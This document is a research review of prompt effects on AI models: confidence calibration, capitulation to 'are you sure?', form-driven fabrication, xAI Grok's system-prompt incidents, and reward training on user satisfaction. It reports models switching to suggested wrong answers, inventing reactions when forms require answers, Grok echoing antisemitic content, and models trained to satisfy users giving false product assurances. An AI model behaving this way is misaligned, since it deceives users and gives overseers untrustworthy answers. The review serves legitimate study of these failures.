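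Along with the two extra false alarms, the developer gets working repairs. When models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests, or about 9 working repairs per 100 programs. But when they rejected a correct program, 29% of the fixes failed the tests or didn't run, so a developer who accepted fixes automatically would damage some good code. Showing the reviewers the results of running the program on the requirement's examples lowered false alarms by 1.5 percentage points with the checked labels. With the corrected labels, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance.

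False alarms can overwhelm the people who have to read them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Nobody compared prompts in this case, and the rewards gave people a reason to submit weak reports whatever prompt they used.

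Adding more reviewers may not help if they all reason from the same description. In the worst case that *Refute-or-Promote* describes, more than 80 agents agreed that OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, had a security flaw, even though some were told to argue against it. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Models do better when they judge a specific warning instead of searching for faults. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method was 93% to 94% accurate at telling real from false warnings produced by conventional software. It still missed more than the companies would accept, so people had to review some of the results. *DeepFact* (2026) reports a similar benefit for factual claims. An auditing agent first checked a set of claims by itself, then compared its verdicts with another agent's and decided between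 them. Its decisions were more accurate than the other agent's, even when the auditor was the weaker of the two. The other agent had done its own research, so the comparison added new evidence as well as a new opinion.

### "Are you sure?"

People often ask a model whether it is sure to get it to check its answer. This can make the model correct a mistake or abandon a right answer, and the result depends heavily on the exact wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark in which the user says "I think you are wrong are you sure?" This wording accuses the model of a mistake as much as it asks for a check. Some versions also name an alternative answer that the model can agree with.

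*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often that kind of suggestion works on current models. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that an expert, a student, another AI or most people had chosen a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.4 switched to the wrong answer in 10.1% of cases, Claude in 14.2%, Gemma 4 in 25.2% and Qwen3-32B in 27.5%. All four switched most often when the claim was about an expert. A neutral "please check your answer", which doesn't suggest a wrong answer, might do much less harm.

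*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) shows how easy it is to misread such results. The researchers tested several phrasings of the same objection on small open models. With one phrasing, the models seemed to abandon under 1% of their answers. With three others, which didn't explicitly ask the model to reconsider or double-check, they seemed to abandon 25% to 30%. Closer reading showed that in most of these cases the model was objecting to the user's premise, for example by replying that it had no friends when told that its friends disagreed.

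A request to confirm can also make a model stop answering. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence favoured neither side, a user who insisted on a claim raised the share of non-answers by 41 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed it for Gemma. The researchers note that the user both applied pressure and asked for confirmation, so either could be responsible. If the evidence can't settle the question, declining to confirm the claim is the right response.

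Whether a second check is worthwhile depends on how often the first answer is right. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and d the share of correct answers that it drops. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d.

Suppose a model drops 10% of its correct answers when questioned. To break even, it must correct 10% of its mistakes if it was right half the time, but 90% of them if it was right 90% of the time. As models improve, routinely asking them to reconsider is therefore more likely to do harm, unless they also drop a smaller share of their correct answers. The design of the check can make a large difference. When Rao and Callison-Burch let models look up the official record while writing a reference, 4.8% of the changes made things worse, compared with 0.8% when the models wrote the reference first and revised it in a separate step.

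## Prompt comparisons: asking for numbers and confidence levels

People ask models for a figure, a range or a percentage confidence because a number seems more careful than "probably" and can be checked later. In recent studies, models' ranges were usually far too narrow, and their percentages were a weak guide to which answers were correct. Most of these studies didn't also ask the same questions without requesting numbers, so they show that models are overconfident but not that asking for numbers caused it. The clearest effect of an instruction comes from forms that require an answer and don't allow "unknown".

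A model can supply a number without knowing the answer, because its training text contains many percentages and ranges and it can write one that looks normal for the topic. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness, with a 95% interval. The researchers calculated the true figures from raw survey data, and published sources don't give them in that form. A model could therefore hardly have memorised them, but it could still write a plausible percentage and interval.

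Stated confidence also looks habitual. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that models favoured multiples of 5 when stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models report almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. One reason may be training that scores a guess above "I don't know".

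### Calibration and coverage

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |accuracy − stated confidence|.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 60 answers and gets 42 of them right, which is 70%. It states 60% for another 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Then

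calibration error = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12.

Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. Of 100 ranges stated at 90% confidence, about 90 should contain it. If only 60 do, the model is missing four times as often as the stated confidence implies. Luck might explain a shortfall of five or six, but not 30. The ranges are too narrow, and adding decimal places, as in "12.4 to 13.1" instead of "12 to 13", does not fix that.

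A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. The range "between 0% and 100%" always contains the right percentage but tells the reader nothing. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but readers can't tell which answers to doubt. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate can come with a one-sided account of the evidence, so calibration can only be one part of a test.

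### How often the ranges contain the truth

Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on FermiEval, a set of estimation puzzles from school science competitions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give only the power of ten, with a range. Across several models, ranges stated at 99% confidence contained the answer about 65% of the time.

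*CausalDS* (2026) gave twelve models data to analyse and asked them to estimate how much one thing affected another.

| Model and task | Confidence requested | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, powers of ten | 90% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, powers of ten | 95% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, powers of ten | 99% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, population statistics | 95% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2, population statistics | 95% | 20.0% |
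| Claude Opus 4.5, population statistics | 95% | 42.6% |
| Twelve models, effects from clean data | 95% | 79% |
| Twelve models, effects from the worst data | 95% | 29% |

The models did much better when they had good data than when they had to rely on memory. In *CausalDS*, 72% of the ranges that missed the true value were centred about right but too narrow, so the models had claimed too much certainty about a reasonable estimate.

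Ambiguous questions may explain some of the misses in the study by Hobor and colleagues. "Extremely high in conscientiousness" could mean several things, and a model that assumed a different cut-off would give a different percentage. But a good range should also allow for that uncertainty. Many of the models sometimes declined to estimate or asked what the question meant, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the questions. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better.

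More reasoning didn't reliably help. The models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, but those ranges didn't contain the true value significantly more often. In a small test, web search more than doubled the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. It seemed to help GPT-5.2, though that could be chance.

The three rows for GPT-4o-mini come closest to testing the instruction, because only the requested confidence changed. Asking for 99% instead of 90% should have produced much wider ranges and far fewer misses, but coverage stayed almost the same. A user who asks for 99% confidence to be on the safe side therefore gets a range that is labelled 99% but is about as likely to miss the true value as one labelled 90%.

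Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it could see only a slice of the possible answers at a time. If the slice holds a share β of the total probability, and the model would otherwise be well calibrated, then

coverage = β × confidence requested.

With β at 0.65, requests for 90% and 99% confidence would give coverage of 59% and 64%, close to the observed values. But a model that gave nearly the same range regardless of the confidence level requested would also produce this pattern.

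### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option before writing one. Researchers with access to these internal probabilities can compare them with the confidence the model states. They can also ask the model the same question ten times and count how often it gives the same answer, so eight identical answers count as 80%.

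Terranova and colleagues compared these methods on 23 open models with 1,000 questions in each of seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, confidence expressed in words, and finally stated percentages. Some stated percentages were below 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

Internal probabilities lose this advantage when a model writes its answer freely. In a smaller test without answer options, their calibration error was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for confidence stated in words. The researchers explain that the probabilities then reflect how fluent the text is. Both errors are very large, so neither method would be reliable there.

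Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied what stated confidence measures. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence; chance would give 0.5. Numerical ratings from four models scored between 0.51 and 0.68, and internal probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

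The ratings were considerably better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. A user may therefore learn more from a stated confidence of 90% about what the model will do next than about whether it is right. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test, although all four models got fewer than half of the test's questions right.

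*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and internal probability on individual questions, across 30 open models. Neither is a perfect measure of uncertainty, but a user who sees only the stated confidence learns very little about the internal probability.

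The same difference appears in ranges. When Epstein and colleagues built GPT-4o-mini's ranges from its internal probabilities, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for requests of 90%, 95% and 99%. So the model had some information about its uncertainty that the ranges it wrote didn't reflect. But at the 90% level, the new ranges scored worse on a measure that also penalises width.

### Changing the request

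In the most direct paired-prompt test, Zhang and colleagues removed the request for a confidence score. Accuracy did not change, and the internal probabilities changed very little, so asking for a score did not make the answers worse in this test. The score could still mislead a reader who believed it.

In the study by Terranova and colleagues, the calibration error of the models' internal probabilities rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when the prompt asked for a hedged answer and gave five examples. The examples could explain part of that rise. But the hedges themselves were better calibrated than the percentages the same models gave, which is some evidence that models report uncertainty better when asked for a hedge than when asked for a percentage.

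Other parts of the prompt can change a model's stated confidence without making it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question, and all three raised stated confidence while weakening its link with internal probability. Telling the model to base its score on its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to the exact wording of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and the wording and found that larger models' scores were more stable. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet received two versions of the request on 100 questions, and the scores from the two versions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The correlation could be this high even if one version raised all the scores.

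Searches in December 2026 found no experiment comparing a model's answers to the same questions when asked for a single figure and when asked for a range. It is therefore unknown whether "give an exact figure" makes the estimate worse or only hides how uncertain it is.

### Room for "unknown"

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that demanding an answer can produce false information. Thirteen models were shown a social media post with thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but not the text of any reply, and were asked to describe how people had reacted. One version of the prompt asked for a few sentences, another provided a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and the last provided a form with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often six of the models made up a reaction.

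| Model | Sentences | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form requiring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was almost always honest when it answered in ordinary sentences, but it invented a reaction every time when the only change was that it had to fill in a form. Haiku, by contrast, refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials. Most of the open models usually invented a reaction even in ordinary sentences, so the form could not make them much less honest. They also rarely used the "insufficient evidence" option.

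A separate instruction not to infer people's feelings worked well when models answered in sentences. When they had to fill in the required form, it made no difference for four of the six models Usman tested. A company could therefore write a careful system prompt and lose the benefit when another team adds a form.

These fields asked mainly for moods and themes, so applying the result to numbers requires an inference, which a second test supports. When GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a support call that nobody had transcribed, it invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation. It could write "no quote available" in the quotation field, while the mood field accepted only a fixed set of answers. A field that accepts only a number also leaves no room to say that the information is missing.

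When models are allowed to abstain, they also decline some questions they could have answered. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models, including GPT-5.5, list the information that each question required and rate their support for each item from 0 to 1. The models answered only if their average rating was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all 817 questions, from 13.1% with a prompt that made the models reason and then answer.

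Each model declined about 100 questions on average. It would have got roughly 31 of them wrong and 69 right. Declining 100 questions at random would have avoided only about 13 wrong answers, so the ratings did carry information, even though Şenol doesn't treat them as calibrated probabilities. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, declining pays when

31 × c > 69, or c > 2.2.

That is an easy condition to meet for a drug dose, and perhaps not for a pub quiz.

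A plain instruction can stop some models from answering without evidence. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 questions that came without evidence when instructed to abstain, while GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 38. In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the questions they had enough evidence to answer.

### Do exact numbers raise trust?

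People tend to take precision as a sign of expertise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments in which volunteers judged geography "experts" to be more confident when their answers had more digits. In a price-guessing game, volunteers preferred advisers who said $63 to those who said $60. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies in which people also rated precise information from AI more highly than imprecise information, apparently because they trusted it more.

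A confidence percentage affects trust differently from an exact price. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer came with "high" or "low" confidence, 85% or 30% confidence, sources, or nothing extra. People who saw percentages trusted the chatbot least, significantly less than those who saw the word labels, though the difference was small. One possible reason is that "85%" makes a 15% chance of error explicit, which "high confidence" and an exact price don't.

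The level of confidence also had little influence on accuracy ratings. Across the four designs that showed confidence, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers marked as low confidence 3.62. A warning that an answer is only 30% likely to be right should lower its rating by much more.

People may disagree about what the percentage means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred percentages to word labels and found them more exact. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

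More detail about uncertainty can backfire. In the large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors.

### The case for asking anyway

Hedges also have problems. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, people reading English hedges gave each one a range about 23 percentage points wide on average, and readers of different languages interpreted similar levels of certainty differently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's cautious phrases may reflect a learned writing style rather than its real uncertainty. To score hedges, researchers first have to decide what number each one stands for.

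Numbers can be useful even when they are badly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and combined the answers by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% when the model weighted its votes with one of three phrases, and 78.3% when it used a score from 0 to 10. The test was small and covered only one model, but the finer scale seems to have helped separate better answers from worse ones. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that models' estimates were often no better than a handful of real observations, but still improved later estimates when researchers combined them with data.

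*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues in which some models gave surprisingly well-calibrated confidence levels when simply asked for a number, though the result depended on the model and the phrasing. Training can also help. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a system trained to predict a model's confidence as a number matched that confidence about as well as models trained to hedge in words, or slightly better.

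The best argument for numbers is that they can be corrected. Hobor and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction, which starts with questions whose answers are already known. For each one, they calculated

r = |true value − estimate| / width of the model's range.

They then found the value of r that would have made the ranges contain the correct answer for 95% of these questions, and used it to widen the ranges on new ones. If r is 3 and the model estimates 40% with a range of 35% to 45%, which is 10 points wide, the corrected range extends 30 points either side of the estimate, from 10% to 70%. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and topic they tested, and Epstein and colleagues had similar success with FermiEval.

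The corrected range may be too wide to help with a decision, which is useful to know before making one. But the method requires someone to first collect questions with known answers, and it works only if the new questions resemble them. A company that asks a model for thousands of similar estimates can do this, but someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a supplement can't and sees only the original range.

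## Case reports: instructions given to xAI's Grok

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot Grok to assume that opinions in the media were biased, and to make politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Two days later, Grok was publicly praising Adolf Hitler. Many journalists blamed the new instructions, but xAI ran its own tests and attributed the behavior to other lines in the prompt. The public evidence doesn't settle which instructions were responsible.

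Users of X, Musk's social network, tag @grok in posts to ask questions such as "is this accurate?" The chatbot replies publicly, often in under 450 characters (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). This leaves hardly any room to show the evidence for its fact-checks.

### May 2025: a demand for primary evidence

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. The only known text of the change comes from Grok's output. The Independent reported that this text included the instruction "Highlight the need for more primary data" and a request to stay "skeptical of mainstream narratives that dismiss these claims".

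The next day, a user asked how many Jews died in the Holocaust. Grok gave the figure of about six million, attributed it to "mainstream sources", and added, "I'm skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". Such evidence does exist, and *Musk’s AI bot Grok blames its Holocaust scepticism on programming error* (2025) points out that the figure rests partly on Nazi Germany's own records and on demographic studies. Asking for primary evidence is normally good practice, but Grok treated the evidence as missing and gave that as a reason for doubt.

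The prompt change may well have caused the reply, since the wording is so similar. When a user asked about it, Grok attributed the reply to the change of 14 May, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). But a chatbot's account of its own prompt is unreliable, and reports differ on whether xAI confirmed the explanation. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* attributes the explanation to the company, while The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not clarified the matter.

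Around the same time, xAI told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates this instruction only roughly, to about two months before July. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts only after the May incident, so outsiders can't tell whether the instruction was already in use when Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll. By 18 May, Grok was again putting the toll at six million and citing "extensive historical evidence".

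### July 2025: politically incorrect but "well substantiated"

In June, Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was true, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. He also asked X users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found that their suggestions included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

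The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes lines that xAI added to Grok's published prompt on Sunday 6 July. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, xAI told Grok to find "diverse sources representing all parties". The next instruction was "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", followed by "No need to repeat this to the user". xAI also told Grok to be willing to make "politically incorrect" claims, provided that they were "well substantiated".

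Although much of this prompt sounds like advice to a careful researcher, it assumes bias in the media but not in posts on X, and it tells the model that it needn't mention the assumption. Readers might therefore never learn why an answer discounted newspaper reports. The prompt also doesn't explain what counts as substantiation.

In a thread about Hollywood, Grok treated critics' opinions as enough to substantiate their claims. It had said that films were full of "anti-white stereotypes" and other propaganda, and the blogger thezvi quotes what followed in *No, Grok, No*. Asked whether the claim was true, Grok replied that it was "substantiated by extensive critiques". Asked which group was responsible, it named "Jewish executives" and wrote that critics "substantiate" their influence on content.

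Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) reports that this thread began on Saturday 5 July. The new lines appeared in the published prompt the next day. xAI updated its public copy by hand, so the live prompt may already have contained them. Alternatively, something else may have changed first. eWeek reported that in June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

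The replies became far worse on 8 July, when Grok suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism, named Hitler as the person to deal with them, and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office. When users objected, Grok replied with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy". xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims the same day and stopped Grok from replying on X. Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

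### xAI's explanation

On 12 July, xAI apologised and gave a different cause, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. To find out which lines were responsible, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and running the system again.

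The table compares the lines blamed in press reports with the old lines. *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement, which includes lines the company did not blame.

| Instruction | Where it appeared | Who blamed it |
|---|---|---|
| "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" | Published prompt, from 6 July | Press reports |
| Make politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated" | Published prompt, 6 to 8 July | Press reports |
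| "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" | Old instructions, 7 to 8 July | Not blamed by xAI |
| "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Old instructions, 7 to 8 July | xAI |
| Match the "tone, context and language of the post" | Old instructions, 7 to 8 July | xAI |
| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" | Old instructions, 7 to 8 July | xAI |

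xAI concluded that the lines it blamed had made Grok put being engaging ahead of its "core values" and echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Musk likewise wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On this account, the failure was much closer to sycophancy than to a request for evidence going wrong.

The old instructions also described Grok as a "truth seeking AI" while telling it not to provide "any links or citations". xAI didn't blame this combination for the posts, but the lack of sources would have made any false claim harder for readers to check.

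### Which instructions caused the posts?

xAI's tests are the most direct evidence about the posts of 8 July, because only the company had the model, the complete prompt and the threads that had set Grok off. The timing also fits. The worst posts fell within the 16 hours when the old instructions were active, and the line about "well substantiated" claims had already been in the published prompt for more than a day.

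However, xAI published no failure rates or examples from its ablations. It also had an incentive to blame old code rather than a deliberate change of policy. Willison had first guessed that the lines of 6 July were responsible. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he notes that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. Outsiders therefore had no way to find it before xAI named it.

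Ablations can also miss a cause. Suppose an instruction to offend people and an instruction to make politically incorrect claims were each enough to produce hateful replies. Removing only one would leave the replies unchanged, so both would look harmless. In its statement, xAI doesn't say which combinations of lines it removed, or whether it tested the lines of 6 July at all. Running the same threads with the July lines, with the old instructions, with both and with neither would have shown whether either set was enough to produce the hateful replies or whether it took both.

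The old instructions can't explain the whole episode. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) reported the Hollywood replies on 6 July, the day before the update that xAI blamed. Perhaps an earlier change made Grok more willing to repeat such claims, and the instructions to be engaging and match the tone of a thread then made its replies much worse.

There were other changes too. The blogger thezvi quotes an observer who pointed out that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. Musk's posts also suggested that xAI had been retraining the model. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the wording mattered only because Grok's training had left it so easy to influence.

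An incident earlier in 2025 also suggests that the prompt wasn't the only influence on Grok's answers. In February, xAI removed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers on the subject were still softer in April, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed.

The posts that people saw were also a selected sample. Users could try repeatedly for an outrageous reply and share only the worst. As thezvi points out, a post can contain instructions that are invisible in a screenshot. Selection could make the behaviour look more common than it was, but it can't explain why xAI itself observed the problem and shut the chatbot down. The case is good evidence that a public fact-checker failed badly while it was under instructions to be truthful and substantiate its claims, but poor evidence that those instructions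 caused the failure.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Musk had promised that it would be "maximally truth-seeking", but on contested questions it sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel".

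According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the prompt asked for sources representing all sides and did not tell Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. The behaviour varied. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* describes a user for whom Grok searched for its own earlier opinions and answered "Palestine". Asking "who should one support" instead of "who do you support" produced a longer answer with arguments for both sides.

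xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for those of its maker. On 15 July, the company added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This is much more specific than asking for truth, because it names the sources that the model must not copy. But xAI had also said that it was working on a fix to the model itself, so it evidently didn't expect the new line to be enough.

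Meanwhile, xAI had restored the line about politically incorrect claims, but now required them to be "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In the revised prompt, xAI also told Grok to assume that the views of X users, as well as the media, were biased, and allowed it to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer.

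These changes removed some of the earlier prompt's ambiguity, since a critic's opinion of Hollywood is clearly not empirical evidence. However, the new wording does little to stop a model from picking real statistics that favour one side. In *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, Field reports that the line returned but mentions no second wave of posts like those of 8 July. This only weakly supports xAI's account, because the company had changed so much else in the meantime.

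### The New York Times test

*The New York Times* later ran a test that was closer to a paired-prompt test. Its reporters used xAI's developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder describes the test in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

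FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the *Times* as reporting that, by the 11 July version, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. So if xAI wanted the prompt to move Grok to the right, it only partly controlled the result.

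One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it wrote that "data and analysis suggest" more violent incidents on the left. NPR reported that the evidence showed the opposite. Grok appealed to evidence both times, but it treated the existing research as unusable in the first answer and misreported it in the second. Either answer would have left a reader worse informed than Grok's original reply in June.

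A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This comparison and the one between dates are good evidence that the prompts changed the answers, but they can't show which line was responsible, because each update changed several lines at once. The test also measured political position rather than accuracy, and an answer can become more accurate as it moves right or left.

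### Hidden text in 2026

Searches in December 2026 found no report that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had changed the wording of these instructions during the year. The closest finding was a study of the US midterm elections by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, with web search on. The question ended with "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

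*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate (92%), while GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). These figures exclude 375 refusals by Grok and 313 by GPT. In a smaller test without search, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 races, so its preference for Republicans seems to have depended heavily on what it found online. Its sources included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%.

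Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed about 1,240 extra tokens in a request to Grok, which they could neither see nor remove. That is enough for roughly 900 words of instructions, but nobody outside the company knows what the text contains. It could be instructions on how to choose sources, or routine technical material. Outsiders can add a line to their own prompt and measure what changes, but the hidden text may already contain the same instruction or the opposite one.

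## Training experiments: rewarding facts, detail and satisfied users

Researchers have trained models with rewards for satisfied users, true claims and complete answers. The rewards usually went up, but often because the models had learned to give false assurances, pad answers with irrelevant facts, or refuse to answer.

### What people vote for

Many rewards are based on people's choices between two answers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let users put their own questions to two unnamed models with web search and vote for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning, on a scale where 0 means no association.

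Longer answers did better (0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209). The preference for length was about half as strong when people only wanted to look up a fact.

For roughly 800 of the conversations, a model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so links to irrelevant pages were associated with almost as many extra votes as links to supporting ones. Most users probably didn't open the links. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

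These are correlations, and longer answers may simply be better. The votes carry some information about quality, since three experts agreed with users in 68% of a sample of 100 votes without ties, where chance would give 50%. But training a reward model on such votes does very little to teach it to distinguish relevant sources from irrelevant ones. The reward model in the British persuasion experiments likewise learned to give higher scores to replies with more claims.

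Model judges can have the same bias when they mark answers against a checklist. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which judges with a checklist preferred answers that judges without one rated worse overall. The preferred answers were more complete but less accurate, and they contained more unnecessary material.

### Training for satisfied users

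In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training rewards immediate user satisfaction. The title takes "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for statements made without regard to their truth.

A model played a shop assistant with three products to offer. The customer could see only the prices and asked about one feature, such as whether a television had an OLED screen. The assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or had no information either way, with 1,200 scenarios for each version. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, a small open model, told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

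| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed similarly. Its false assurances rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when it didn't know and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it knew the feature was missing.

After training, a "yes" told the customer much less. The three situations were equally common, so the share of assurances that the assistant had information to support was

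before training: 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) ≈ 73%

after training: 97.8 / (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9) ≈ 39%.

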